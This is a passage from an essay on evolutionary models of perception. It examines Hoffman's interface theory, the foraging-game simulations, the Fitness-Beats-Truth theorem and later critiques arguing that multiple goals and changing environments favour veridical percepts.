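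A single accurate representation can be fatal. Someone who catches a live grenade dies because they judged its position and size correctly, but the same ability would have let them duck. Nanay's claim is therefore about the mechanism that produces accurate representations, which helps with every action the animal might need to take, including those that save its life.

Nanay also argues that such mechanisms escape Godfrey-Smith's trade-off. A frog might do well to notice every red thing and be careless about blue ones, but it needs to locate flies accurately wherever they are, not only on its left. If the frog nearly always places a fly correctly, wherever the fly is, then it can seldom place one where it is not, because each such mistake would also be a failure to represent the fly's real position.

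This is true of all the frog's representations taken together, but not of each kind. Suppose that 99% of flies appear on the left, and that the frog correctly locates 95% of the flies on each side. Out of 10,000 flies, it will represent 590 as being on the right, 95 correctly and 495 by mistake. It is correct 95% of the time overall, but only 16% of the time when it represents a fly as being on the right.

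Mistakes about position and timing can also differ in how much harm they do. In McKay and Efferson's example of an approaching object, the estimated arrival time guides action directly, and an animal that cannot estimate it accurately may do best to estimate too early. Nanay's argument still limits how large a useful error can be, since a badly wrong estimate would make the action fail. But it supports accuracy only about what the action requires. The size of an apple relative to an animal's grip depends on the animal as much as on the apple, so an animal could represent it correctly and know little else about apples.

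### Learning or a fixed belief

An organism could also avoid the trouble of gathering evidence by being born with a belief and never changing it. Elliott Sober examined this option in a 1994 essay, *The Adaptive Advantage of Learning and A Priori Prejudice*. Roche and Sober's formula can be used to compare the two. An organism that never believes the proposition is always wrong when it is true and never wrong when it is false, so e₁ is 1 and e₂ is 0. If learning has an additional cost k, it does better than this fixed belief when

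p × b₁ × (1 − e₁) > (1 − p) × b₂ × e₂ + k

The left side is what the learner gains by recognizing when the proposition is true, and the right side is what it loses through false alarms and through learning itself.

Suppose that snakes are in the reeds 5% of the time, that both kinds of correct judgment are worth 1, and that a learner judges correctly 90% of the time. Compared with a frog that never believes in snakes, the learner gains 0.045 by detecting snakes and loses 0.095 through false alarms, even if learning uses no resources. The frog that never believes in snakes therefore does better, and it is right more often, 95% of the time. Ignoring the evidence can produce more true beliefs than following it if the evidence is poor and one state is much more common than the other.

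If recognizing a snake is worth ten times as much as recognizing safe reeds, the learner gains 0.45 and still loses only 0.095. It therefore does better than the frog with the fixed belief, despite being right less often, as long as learning itself reduces its payoff by less than 0.355. The learner would also do better if snakes became common enough. If they were in the reeds 30% of the time, the fixed belief would be right 70% of the time and the learner still 90%. A fixed belief is accurate only while the world stays much as it was when selection favored it, but a learner can do well whether snakes are rare or common if its cues remain equally informative.

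## Foraging games and the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Decision models can explain why an animal acts as if it had a false belief, but they mostly leave open how much it can learn about the world through its senses. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that natural selection has made the perceptions of all animals, including humans, unlike the world in almost every respect. He and his colleagues support this claim with simulated foraging games, a theorem about choice under uncertainty, and a count of the payoff functions that preserve the world's structure.

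### Red and green territories

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, simulated contests between players who perceive the same world in different ways. In the simplest game, players from a very large population meet in random pairs. Each pair faces three territories that contain between 1 and 100 units of food, with every amount equally likely. One player takes a territory, the other takes one of the remaining two, and each gets a payoff equal to the food in its territory. Payoffs count as fitness, so strategies spread according to the replicator equation:

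growth of a strategy's share = share × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff)

A "truth" player perceives the exact amount of food in each of three territories. A "simple" player sees only green for amounts above some boundary and red for the rest, and picks a green territory at random if there is one. Each bit of information a player uses reduces its payoff by a fixed amount. The simple player uses 3 bits, one per territory, and the truth player uses about 20. The simple player also chooses first whenever the two meet, because seeing more takes more time.

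Simple players drove truth players to extinction for most positions of the boundary. Mark and colleagues emphasize the cost of information, but the head start matters at least as much. The best boundary is at about 58 units. With that boundary and free information, their formulas give these average payoffs:

| Player | Against a simple player | Against a truth player |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 59.1 | 69.7 |
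| Truth | 55.1 | 63.0 |

The simple player does better than the truth player against either type of opponent, so it takes over even when there is no penalty for gathering information. If a coin toss decided who chose first, the simple player's average against a truth player would fall to 57.2, and the truth player's average against a simple player would rise to 65.3. Truth players would then take over if the penalty for gathering information were small enough.

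The game also shows that a forager may need little precision. A player who chooses first with one bit of information about each territory averages 69.7 units, compared with 75.5 for a perfect chooser and 50.5 for a random one. In a related simulation with two resources, players with evenly spaced boundaries gained nothing from having more than about ten boundaries, even when the extra information carried no penalty.

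Making the world more complicated did not consistently help the truth players. With seven territories and four unrelated resources, they could win as long as information took no more than 11.6% of their expected payoff. When the four resources always rose and fell together, the limit was about 1%, because a simple player who saw only the food also learned about the other resources without giving up any more payoff.

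None of this favors false percepts over true ones. The simple player's percepts are coarse, but they are veridical in the sense that they preserve order, since every green territory has more food than every red one.

### Payoffs that peak in the middle

To test percepts that do not preserve order, Mark and colleagues changed the payoffs to a bell-shaped function that was highest at 50 units of water, since too little or too much water is fatal. Three strategies competed. The exact perceiver distinguished all 100 amounts. The order-preserving player had three percepts, for low, middle and high amounts, and preferred the middle one. The interface player also had three percepts but grouped amounts by payoff, so one percept could mean either somewhat too little or somewhat too much.

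These are their average payoffs against an interface player, first with free information and then with a price that takes 10% of the exact perceiver's expected payoff:

| Strategy | Free information | Costly information |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Order-preserving, three percepts | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Interface, three percepts | 61.8 | 61.4 |

The exact perceiver won when information took less than about 4% of its payoff. Above that, the interface player won. The order-preserving player died out whenever the population included interface players, though its payoffs were only about 5% lower. In a game with 30 territories, the interface player won even when information took only 2.8% of the payoff. With 30 resources in each territory, 0.5% was enough.

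Memory accounted for about three quarters of the exact perceiver's total penalty, because the simulation penalized each player for storing a separate payoff for every percept. A real animal could instead use a simple rule, such as "the closer to 50, the better". If the rule needed almost no memory, the penalty per bit could be about five times as high before the exact perceiver lost its advantage.

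Mark and colleagues say their simulations show that selection can drive truth to extinction, not that it always does. *The interface theory of perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash 2015) makes the much stronger claim that veridical perceptions survive "only if fitness varies monotonically with truth", meaning that more of the resource is always better or always worse. The earlier simulations contradict this, because the exact perceiver won even when the payoff peaked at an intermediate amount of the resource, as long as gathering information reduced its fitness only slightly. The stronger claim is more plausible for animals with only a few percepts.

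### Robots and bananas

The 2015 paper also describes a simulation by Justin Mark in which percepts evolved from random beginnings. Robots foraged on a grid whose squares each held between 0 and 10 cans. The payoffs for taking 0 through 10 cans were 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0, respectively. Each robot saw a square as either red or green. Eleven genes, one for each possible number of cans, determined the color, so there were 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible encodings. Other genes determined how the robot moved. The robots that collected the most points were more likely to be parents of the next generation.

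After 500 generations, many robots were skilled foragers, and all of these used one color for squares with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans and the other color for the rest. The average payoff was 0.5 for squares of the first color and 6.6 for squares of the second. Hoffman and colleagues compare this with an order-preserving encoding that uses one color for 0 to 5 cans and the other for 6 to 10. Its average payoffs are 4.8 and 3.8, which are close enough to make color a poor guide to payoff, though the researchers say they would be equal.

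In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez rebuilt the argument in a form that makes the strategies easy to compare. An agent sees three bananas, whose colors fall on a scale from 0 (green) through yellow to 1 (black). Nutritional value follows a bell curve that peaks at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The agent's visual system converts each color into one of four ranked signals, and the agent takes the banana with the highest signal.

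If food value rose with the color number, the best encoding would preserve order and earn 0.7362 on average. With the bell curve, the best order-preserving encoding earns 0.4791, while the best interface encoding earns 0.6747. The interface encoding gives its top signal to a narrow band around perfect yellow, its next signal to a band on each side, and so on outward.

The psychologist John Hummel objected that the order-preserving perceivers in Hoffman's argument lose because their categories are badly placed. In the robot example, if the boundary were between 2 and 3 cans instead of in the middle, the two colors would have average payoffs of 1.3 and 5.5, making them a much better guide to payoff. A third color would remove the disadvantage, because a robot that saw 0 or 1 cans as "few", 2 to 8 as "some" and 9 or 10 as "many" could preserve order and make every distinction the evolved robots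 made.

Martínez's figures have a similar explanation. His agent must always prefer the highest signal, so an order-preserving agent has to prefer black bananas to yellow ones. If it could rank the signals in any order, it would earn about 0.65 with boundaries at 0.34, 0.60 and 0.75 by preferring the second band, then the third, then the first. Most of the gap between 0.4791 and 0.6747 therefore comes from the fixed preference. Mark and colleagues let their order-preserving player prefer its middle percept and optimized its boundaries, which may be why it lost by only about 5%. That figure is the better measure of how much an animal with few percepts and one task loses by preserving order. When the payoff also depends on a second cue, Martínez finds that the order-preserving encoding wins.

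### Space as a desktop

In their interface theory of perception, Hoffman and colleagues compare perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon in the corner of the screen may stand for a text file, but the file itself isn't blue, rectangular or in the corner. The icon is useful because the user can drag it to the trash to delete the file, without having to deal with voltages and transistors. In this theory, space and time are our desktop and physical objects are its icons.

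This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that color or taste exists only in the perceiver. Many vision scientists accept that about color but think we see the shapes and positions of objects more or less as they are. On the interface theory, a snake's length is no more a feature of the world than its color is. Hoffman and colleagues still think we should take our percepts seriously, though not literally. They wouldn't pick up a snake even though they consider it only an icon, just as they wouldn't carelessly drag a computer icon to the trash, since they could lose hours of work.

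They also reject measurement as a test of whether perception is accurate. Measuring with a ruler may confirm that a rock is five feet away, but the result uses the same spatial terms as perception, and those terms are in dispute. Agreement between people doesn't help either. They point out that all flies agree that dung tastes great, and members of a species may share the same misleading interface.

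The foraging games give this claim little direct support. Every simulated player could tell the three territories apart, and the players differed only in how they perceived the amounts inside. Mark's robots all saw correctly which square lay to the north. No player had a scrambled perception of where things were, so the games cannot show that such a player would win. Hoffman and colleagues generalize from quantities to space, arguing that payoffs will rarely match the structure of the world, whatever that structure is.

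### The theorem and its example

The players in these games had different percepts. In the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem, Prakash and colleagues instead compare two ways of using the same percepts. An animal receives a signal from each available territory, and each signal could have come from several states of the world. The animal knows how common each state is, how likely each state is to produce each signal, and how much fitness each state would give it. It can then use either of two strategies:

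- "Truth" finds the single most probable state behind each signal, looks up the fitness of that state, and chooses the signal with the highest result.
- "Fitness-only" calculates the expected fitness of each signal, averaged over all the states that could have produced it, and chooses the signal with the highest average.

Their example has three foods and two signals, but it uses the same numbers as the example of the frog choosing between pools by taste. The Truth strategy corresponds to the frog that assumed each pool was the most likely kind for its taste, so it chose taste A and averaged 5. The Fitness-only strategy corresponds to the frog that compared expected payoffs, chose taste B and averaged 6.6.

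According to the theorem, if we consider all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of percepts. Strict dominance here means that Fitness-only eventually takes over the population. The bound is 60% for six percepts and about 98% for 100. For three percepts it is zero, and for the two in the example it is −1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the example.

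### Walking through the proof

Prakash and colleagues published their paper on the theorem in *Acta Biotheoretica* in 2021. In the abstract, they describe the theorem as measuring how far the Fitness-only strategy dominates and how this dominance grows with the number of percepts. An earlier preprint gives the bound and a proof that uses a two-player game. One player chooses a territory, and the other chooses from what is left. If both want the same one, each has an even chance of getting it.

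The proof compares four average payoffs. In the frog example, they are:

| Player | Against Fitness-only | Against Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-only | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Truth | 5 | 5.8 |

Two Fitness-only players both want taste B, so each gets 6.6 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 5.8. Two Truth players both want taste A and also average 5.8. When a Fitness-only player meets a Truth player, each gets the taste it wants. Fitness-only does better than Truth against either type of opponent, so it takes over the population.

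The same reasoning works whenever the strategies have different first choices. Fitness-only gets the territory with the highest expected fitness, and Truth gets a worse one. In the proof, the only obstacle is the case where both prefer the same territory, so the remaining step is to estimate how often that happens.

With n percepts, the preprint counts n ways for the two strategies to choose the same territory. It divides this by n(n − 1)/2, which is the number of ways to pick two different territories:

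n ÷ [n(n − 1)/2] = 2 / (n − 1)

Subtracting the result from 1 gives the bound. But this count is wrong, because the matching choices in the numerator are not among the pairs in the denominator. With two percepts, the formula gives an impossible probability of 2 that the strategies agree. If each strategy can choose any of n territories, n of the n² combinations match. If all combinations were equally likely, the strategies would agree with probability 1/n, and so would differ more often than the bound requires. Correcting the count alone would therefore not harm the theorem.

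The more serious problem is the assumption that all combinations are equally likely. Both strategies use the same probabilities and fitness values, and the state that Truth relies on also has the most weight in Fitness-only's average, so their choices should tend to agree. Suppose there are ten states and ten signals, and each state always produces its own signal. Both strategies then identify every state with certainty and always make the same choice, whatever the payoffs. Fitness-only therefore never strictly dominates in this case, although the bound puts the probability that it does at 7/9 or more.

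Prakash and colleagues mainly have in mind a world with infinitely many states behind each percept, and they defend the assumption by saying that fitness functions and priors can be almost anything. If fitness could jump wildly from one state to the next, the fitness of the most likely state would be a poor guide to the average fitness. But if states that cause the same percept have similar payoffs, the two strategies will usually agree. The bound therefore depends on how often payoffs jump this way, and the proof does not specify a probability distribution over fitness functions that would settle this.

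Another slip in the preprint makes the result look weaker than it is. When both strategies prefer the same territory, the proof always gives Fitness-only its second choice against Truth, but under the game's rules it should get its first choice half the time. With this corrected, Fitness-only never does worse than Truth against either opponent, for any number of percepts, and proving this requires no counting. The result is unsurprising, because a strategy that always picks the highest expected fitness can hardly have a lower expected fitness than its rival.

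### What the theorem compares

Both strategies in the theorem have the same percepts, so the theorem cannot show that selection favors one kind of percept over another. An animal with an order-preserving encoding could use either strategy. The exact perceiver in the 2010 games knew how much food each territory held, whereas "Truth" in the theorem has to guess and then treats its guess as certain.

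Vision scientists often describe the visual system as choosing the most probable scene. Prakash and colleagues gave Truth the same rule because it offers the best chance of being exactly right. They acknowledge other rules, such as averaging the possible states. But an animal that cared about the truth could keep the whole probability distribution instead of settling on one state, and use it to decide, like the frog that knew the chance of a snake was 20%. It would then make the same choices as Fitness-only, because it would be doing the same calculation.

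The fitness-only strategy therefore does no worse for being well informed, and it needs accurate probabilities to calculate expected fitness. Prakash and colleagues reply that they put both strategies in this framework only so that the strategies could compete. They think real perceptual systems do not infer states of the objective world, and that selection simply tunes percepts to expected fitness. That may be true, but the theorem does not establish it, because neither strategy it compares works that way.

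The difference matters when payoffs change. Prakash and colleagues say the theorem still applies, because at any moment both strategies face the same fitness function. This assumes the animal knows the new function and can recalculate. If the ideal pools lost their value, a frog with accurate probabilities could work out at once that taste A was now better, worth about 3.5 compared with 2.6, but a frog with only an inherited liking for taste B would keep choosing B. Angelucci and colleagues argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that in a changing environment, picking up apparently useless information increases fitness up to a point, even for an animal that uses no more bits than its rival.

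### How often payoffs preserve structure

In a later paper, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) take a more general approach, asking what proportion of all possible payoff functions preserve the structure of the world. They consider four structures: orders, such as more and less; permutations, or rearrangements of objects; cycles, like the hours on a clock; and the groupings of states to which we assign probabilities. For each, they conclude that this proportion shrinks toward zero as the number of states grows.

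Orders are the easiest case to check. If a resource comes in three amounts and there are three possible payoffs, then 3³, or 27, functions assign a payoff to each amount. In 17 of them, the payoff preserves or reverses the order of the amounts, meaning that it never falls or never rises as the amount increases. With five amounts and five payoffs, only 247 of the 3,125 possible functions do this, or about 8%. With ten of each, about 1 in 54,000 do.

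The count is correct, but it covers payoffs, not percepts. An animal's percepts can preserve the order of a quantity and still let it choose well when the payoff peaks in the middle, as with the frog that had eleven percepts. To conclude that percepts lose this order, we must also assume either that they carry information only about payoffs or that the animal has too few of them to carry information about both payoffs and order.

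The count also weights every payoff function equally. Most of these functions are jagged, so that one level of salt might be ideal, the next fatal and the one after that ideal again. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* defends equal weights as the only unbiased choice and says that anyone who prefers other weights must explain why natural selection would require them. Chemistry and physiology offer an explanation, because a slight change in salinity usually has a slight effect on an egg, and so similar states tend to have similar payoffs. Martínez quotes the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, who calls it "unwarranted" to assume that payoffs have little relation to the structure of the world.

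Prakash and colleagues argue that selection would not favor the world's real structure even if payoffs nearly preserved it, because such payoffs would also come close to preserving countless structures that the world does not have. This is a fair point about what selection favors, but such payoffs might still produce nearly accurate percepts, since a percept close to the real structure is approximately accurate even if it is also close to others.

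### Are payoffs facts too?

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen (not L. Jonathan Cohen, who wrote about reasoning) objects that payoffs are facts too. If a frog perceives a pool as good for its eggs, and it is, the perception is accurate. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) similarly argues that Hoffman's work shows at most that perception represents something other than what we usually suppose. It might represent affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what the environment offers an animal, such as something to eat or to climb.

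Cohen also argues that we cannot call a percept inaccurate until we know what it represents. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* answers an objection of this kind by pointing out that an error-correcting code can detect a corrupted message even if no one knows what the message means. But the code works because the sender and receiver have agreed in advance which strings of symbols are valid. With perception, the dispute is about what the percept should be compared with. Hoffman and colleagues themselves say that an interface percept is a poor copy of the amount of food but a good copy of its payoff.

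Cohen's objection limits Hoffman's conclusion. If the theory is right, perception hides many facts about the world but correctly represents what the world can do for the animal. This does not restore the view that Hoffman attacks, since percepts that were accurate only about payoffs would reveal little about how the world is apart from the animal.

### Moving through space

In *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, Robert Worden accepts the theorem but thinks it applies only to simple choices, such as which territory to take in the foraging game. An animal that runs, lands or grasps has to make a long series of finely graded movements, all of which depend on where things are. Worden argues that any distortion in the animal's internal model of space would make at least some of these movements worse. In his view, "fitness needs truth" for the control of movement, and fitness beats truth only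 where a shortcut is good enough, as in deciding whether to eat.

In reply to arguments from successful action, Hoffman and colleagues say that an animal can guide its actions by learning how its percepts change when it acts, even if it knows nothing else about what lies behind them. They support this with their Invention of Symmetry Theorem, which shows that when an animal's percepts change in a regular way as it acts, the world behind them need not have the same symmetry. For example, if four quarter turns bring back the animal's original view, the world could still be in a new state, provided that the new state causes the same percept as the old one.

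In a video game, a player can walk around a house on the screen, although nothing inside the computer is shaped like a house. Worden's argument cannot prove that the world is really three-dimensional, because he assumes from the start that it is.

But the theorem also assumes that each action changes the world in a way that matches the change in percepts. If two states cause the same percept, the same action must take them to states that again share a percept. In the video game, the memory contains numbers that change just as the coordinates of a house would. So even if the world is nothing like space as we experience it, the percepts capture something real about it, namely how its states change when the animal acts. The interface player in the foraging games captured much less with its percept for "too little or too much".

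### Does the theory undermine itself?

Like Plantinga's naturalist, Hoffman seems to rely on beliefs that his own conclusion gives him reason to doubt. Biologists based the theory of evolution on observations of organisms, fossils and, later, DNA. If these are only icons, it is not obvious why we should believe a theory about them. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* replies that the argument needs only the abstract core of the theory: things vary, some variants are selected, and those are retained. This process could occur in a world without organisms or DNA, and some writers have applied the idea to music and languages.

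The reply works for the mathematics, which does not depend on what the world contains, but it works less well for the connection between the mathematics and human perception. To conclude that selection shaped our percepts in a particular way, we need to know that selection produced us and what kinds of payoffs our ancestors faced. Hoffman and colleagues argue that payoffs usually peak at intermediate amounts because animals must keep their water, salt and oxygen within limits. This claim is about physical substances and bodies, and the evidence for it comes from perception.

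The argument could instead be a reductio, which starts from an opponent's assumptions and derives a contradiction. The 2021 abstract suggests something like this, since it presents the theorem as a consequence of assuming that perception infers states of the objective world. Someone who believed both that we see the world as it is and that selection shaped our senses would have to give up one of the two. A reductio would avoid the charge of self-defeat, but it would not show which belief to give up. It would also work only if selection eliminated accurate percepts under the conditions the opponent accepts. In the 2010 games, whether selection did so depended on how much payoff players gave up for information and how few percepts they had.

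## Models of perception that must serve many goals

In the foraging games, an animal's percepts usually had to serve a single payoff function. Real animals use the same senses to find food, avoid predators and choose where to breed. An encoding that groups states of the world by their payoff for one goal may merge states whose differences matter a great deal for another.

The frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools shows how a second goal can change which encoding is best. As before, there are eleven equally common salinity levels, the egg payoffs rise from 0 at either extreme to 20 in the middle, and the frog has two percepts. Suppose that it also eats larvae, worth 30 at the freshest level, 27 at the next, and so on down to 0 at the saltiest. For each goal the frog compares two random pools and takes the one whose percept goes with the higher average payoff, choosing at random if both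 look the same. It then averages:

| Levels that the two percepts separate | Eggs | Larvae | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 from all others | 13.6 | 15.0 | 28.6 |
| 1–6 from 7–11 | 10.6 | 19.1 | 29.7 |
| 1–4 from 5–11 | 11.4 | 18.8 | 30.2 |

The first encoding is the interface strategy for eggs. It is useless for finding larvae, because both of its percepts have the same average larva payoff, 15. The third encoding preserves order, and no other way of dividing the levels between two percepts yields a higher payoff. To benefit from it, the frog must prefer the saltier percept when it lays eggs and the fresher one when it eats.

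The result depends on how much the second goal is worth. If the larva payoffs fell from 20 to 0 instead of from 30 to 0, an encoding that separated levels 4–9 from the rest would narrowly beat the best order-preserving one, 24.08 to 24.05.

### Evolving percepts for up to 2,000 goals

Berke and colleagues tested the effect of many goals with simulations modeled on Justin Mark's foraging robots. Each run began with 1,000 agents, whose random encodings assigned one of two colors to each of 11 resource levels. Each generation foraged for 100 rounds. In each round, the agents chose among 2 to 11 resources under a payoff function drawn from a fixed set. They knew the function, worked out which color had the higher expected payoff, and took a resource of that color. Agents with higher total payoffs tended to leave more offspring, and each color assignment an offspring inherited had a 0.1% chance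 of flipping.

The researchers excluded payoff functions that only rose or only fell, since these favor order-preserving encodings trivially. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each size of set, and counted the runs in which the most common final encoding preserved order:

| Payoff functions in the set | Runs won by an order-preserving encoding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
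| 2,000 | 97% |

Only about 1% of the possible encodings preserve order, so the last figure is far from what chance would produce. The 8% in the first row is weaker evidence, because those encodings tended to evolve when the payoff function happened to be higher at one end of the scale, so an encoding tuned to payoff preserved order by accident.

An animal may not need hundreds of goals if its goals are different enough. In a second set of simulations, each with two payoff functions, order-preserving encodings won every run when the functions overlapped by only 10% to 11%. They won 91% of runs when the overlap was about half, and about 10% when the two functions were nearly identical. The second set used broader payoff functions than the first, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

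The test for a veridical encoding was weak, since an encoding passed if it had a single boundary between its two colors. In the runs with 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of the final agents had a boundary between levels five and six. These agents could only tell low levels from high ones. Another 11% had nearly the same encoding but failed the test because they had the wrong color at one extreme. Berke and colleagues conclude that people probably perceive the world "in a highly veridical way", but the simulations support the narrower claim that varied goals favor percepts that preserve the order of a quantity.

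Their result also requires similar resource levels to have similar payoffs. They expect that no encoding would have an advantage if payoffs varied randomly from one level to the next. Prakash and colleagues, by contrast, gave equal weight to every possible payoff function, including those that assign very different payoffs to similar levels.

### Could percepts change with the goal?

Berke's agents could change their preferences with each goal, but their percepts stayed the same. If percepts could change too, the frog might have a different interface for each goal, seeing pools one way when it was ready to lay eggs and another way when it was hungry. Having more goals would then create no pressure for accurate perception.

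Cognitive impenetrability is the claim that goals and beliefs cannot influence perception in this way. Visual illusions offer some support for it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear to have different lengths, even after the viewer has measured them. Some experiments seemed to show the opposite, such as one reporting that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. But later researchers found that this effect vanished when they gave participants another reason for wearing the backpack. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that the question remains deeply controversial, and they make their argument conditional on perception being impenetrable.

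Partial flexibility would weaken the argument but not defeat it. Even if the frog's percepts changed with its goals, its sense organs would still have to distinguish any two salinity levels that at least one of its interfaces distinguished. The pressure to preserve distinctions would then apply to an earlier stage of processing, and the frog's experience at any one moment could still be an interface.

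An animal might also have enough percepts to devote one to each goal. Berke and colleagues accept that this could produce an interface, and say that their result holds where goals far outnumber the dimensions an animal can perceive. Yet interfaces for different goals can be more accurate together than separately. Suppose the frog has one percept for whether a pool is at levels 4–8, which are good for eggs, and another for whether it is at levels 1–4, which are good for larvae. Together they sort pools into four groups in order of salinity (levels 1–3, 4, 5–8 and 9–11).

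### Which way to go

Even for a single goal, an animal may need to perceive more than how good things are for it. The vision scientist Barton Anderson made this objection to Hoffman's theory in 2015. Hoffman treats animals' need to keep salt and water within limits as a reason to expect interfaces, but Anderson drew the opposite conclusion. An animal whose percept tracks only the payoff can tell that something is wrong but not whether it has too much or too little salt or water, so it does not know what to do. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, credits Anderson with identifying the core logical issue in the debate.

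The objection fits the argument about many goals, because drinking and eating salt are different actions with different payoff functions. "Too salty" and "not salty enough" have the same payoff for laying eggs but opposite payoffs for moving to fresher water. A frog that couldn't tell them apart could try one way and notice whether conditions improved, but it would sometimes make things worse first. The objection supports only modest accuracy, since the frog could choose which way to go with just three percepts, for too little, enough and too much salt.

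Some bark beetles choose a host tree by both its odor and the color of its bark. Martínez built a model of this choice in which the bark's color determines whether a weak or a strong odor is best. Odor strength runs from 0 to 1, and a beetle chooses among three trees using four odor signals. The payoff peaks at an odor strength of 0.2 if the bark is dark and 0.8 if it is light, and each payoff curve has a standard deviation of 0.15. The two kinds of bark are equally common, and the beetle can see which kind it faces.

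With the best order-preserving encoding, the beetle scored 0.6610 on average by taking the weakest odor signal on dark bark and the strongest on light bark. It scored 0.3952 with an interface encoding tuned to one kind of bark and 0.4382 with one tuned to both. Martínez found that the order-preserving encoding did better once the two peaks were more than about one standard deviation apart.

However, only the order-preserving beetle in this comparison can reverse its preference when the bark changes. If interface beetles could do so too, they could earn about 0.65 under these payoffs by using one signal for odors between 0.06 and 0.34, another for those between 0.66 and 0.94, a third for all other odors below 0.5, and a fourth for all others above 0.5. Most of the reported gap therefore comes from the ability to switch preferences. The model still supports a weaker conclusion, because even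 this interface never uses the same signal for an odor below 0.5 and one above it. Berke's simulations do not have this problem, since every agent could switch.

### When payoffs change over time

An animal with only one goal may still face several payoff functions if its environment changes. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception*, argue that Hoffman's group overlooked this. They accept that an interface does best in a constant environment, but in their own models, where payoffs vary with the environment, a partly accurate strategy wins.

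Angelucci et al. illustrate the idea with sparrows that eat worms. Sparrows look for large worms, so a mutation that makes worms smaller spreads, and a sparrow then needs more worms. A sparrow with an interface tuned to the old payoffs still treats the old number of worms as ideal, and its visual system may take generations to adjust. A sparrow that perceives the worms more accurately can move to a place where they are larger or more plentiful. J. Mattes's *The Case Against The Case Against Reality* (2026) uses the code and data that Berke's group published. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues cite Mattes's paper alongside this work on environmental change.

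In the frog example, accurate perception helps when payoffs change, but only if the frog can learn new preferences. Suppose the best salinity for eggs moves from level 6 to level 10, and the whole payoff curve moves with it. The percept for levels 4–8 now has an average payoff of 5.4, and the percept for all other levels has 9.7. A frog with this interface could learn to reverse its preference, but it would gain little. For a frog that separates levels 1–6 from 7–11, the averages are 0.3 and 16.6, so it would gain far more by learning to prefer the saltier percept. If it could not learn, it would go on choosing the fresher pools, which used to be slightly better, and would average 0.3.

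An interface is therefore at a disadvantage when conditions change too quickly for selection to adjust percepts but slowly enough for individuals to learn. When conditions change more slowly, selection could replace one interface with another.

### The distinctions that selection keeps

Simulations can show that having more goals favors accuracy in the cases tried, but not exactly which distinctions an encoding should keep. Dalla Riva proved a general result about this in 2026, using a model in which a task assigns a value to every state of the world. The animal has one fixed encoding and must estimate the value of the current state from its percept. Its best estimate is the average value of the states that cause that percept, and its loss is the average squared error.

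The loss depends only on which pairs of states share a percept. For any two states a and b, let D be how much their values differ across tasks:

D(a, b) = average over tasks of (value of a − value of b)²

The average gives more weight to tasks that are more frequent or that matter more for fitness. If P is how common a state or percept is, then

loss = sum over all merged pairs of [P(a) × P(b) / P(shared percept)] × D(a, b)

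If the frog only lays eggs, levels 1 and 11 both have a payoff of 0, so D is 0 and merging them does no harm. If finding larvae is equally important, D is (0² + 30²) / 2 = 450, and merging them is a serious mistake.

Dalla Riva calls two states separated when D is greater than zero, which means that some task of nonzero weight gives them different values. The loss is zero exactly when no two separated states share a percept. This condition, ecological veridicality, means that the encoding keeps every distinction the animal's tasks require. New tasks can add to these distinctions but can't remove any. With eggs as its only task, the frog needs six percepts, one for each of the six payoffs from 0 to 20. When larvae are added, it needs all eleven.

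Ecological veridicality does not require percepts to preserve order. Eleven different percepts would satisfy the theorem even if neighboring salinity levels looked nothing alike to the frog. Hoffman could describe this as an interface with more icons. The frog would have enough information to work out the order, but it might have to learn separately what each percept meant.

The theorem also applies to estimating values, and many decisions require less than that. A frog that only accepts or rejects pools for its eggs could manage with two percepts instead of six.

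A positive D also doesn't guarantee that selection will preserve a distinction. A single task would separate all eleven levels if no two had the same payoff, but the advantage of telling some of them apart might be tiny. Dalla Riva simulated 500 agents over 5,000 generations, with eleven states, eleven available percepts and six families of tasks. In the family where even the smallest D was substantial, about 63% of agents ended up with a different percept for every state. In another family, where the smallest D was about a fifth as large, about 17% did. In the other four, the share was close to zero because mutation merged states faster than selection could separate them. The number of tasks per generation made almost no difference within a family.

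The most accurate population also had the highest average loss. In the other families, agents merged many states, but this hardly affected their payoffs. An animal's success at its tasks is therefore a poor guide to how many distinctions it perceives.

### Running short of percepts

An animal with fewer percepts than its tasks require has to merge some states that it needs to tell apart. According to Dalla Riva, the best encoding is then the division of states with the smallest total loss, much like sorting points into a fixed number of clusters. This encoding tends to merge states that are rare or that have similar values in the most important tasks. A bird of prey whose success depends mostly on hunting might perceive fine differences in movement but only coarse differences in the texture of still objects. Berke's agents also had too few percepts, with two for eleven levels. Dalla Riva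 points out that they could not be fully accurate, and that they evolved toward the best available two-way split.

The four-state world of Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. They enumerated all 15 ways of grouping the equally likely states 00, 01, 10 and 11, and calculated the best possible score for each grouping on each task. Five of the groupings show the effect of adding percepts when an animal must sometimes name the left-hand digit and sometimes the right-hand one:

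| Grouping of states | Percepts | Left digit correct | Right digit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01; 10 and 11 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 00, 01 and 10; 11 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 00 and 11; 01; 10 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 00 and 01; 10; 11 | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| All separate | 4 | 100% | 100% |

With two percepts, an animal can do one task perfectly and guess at the other, or be fairly good at both. If the tasks are equally common, it averages 75% correct either way, and no two-percept grouping does better. It needs four percepts to do both tasks perfectly.

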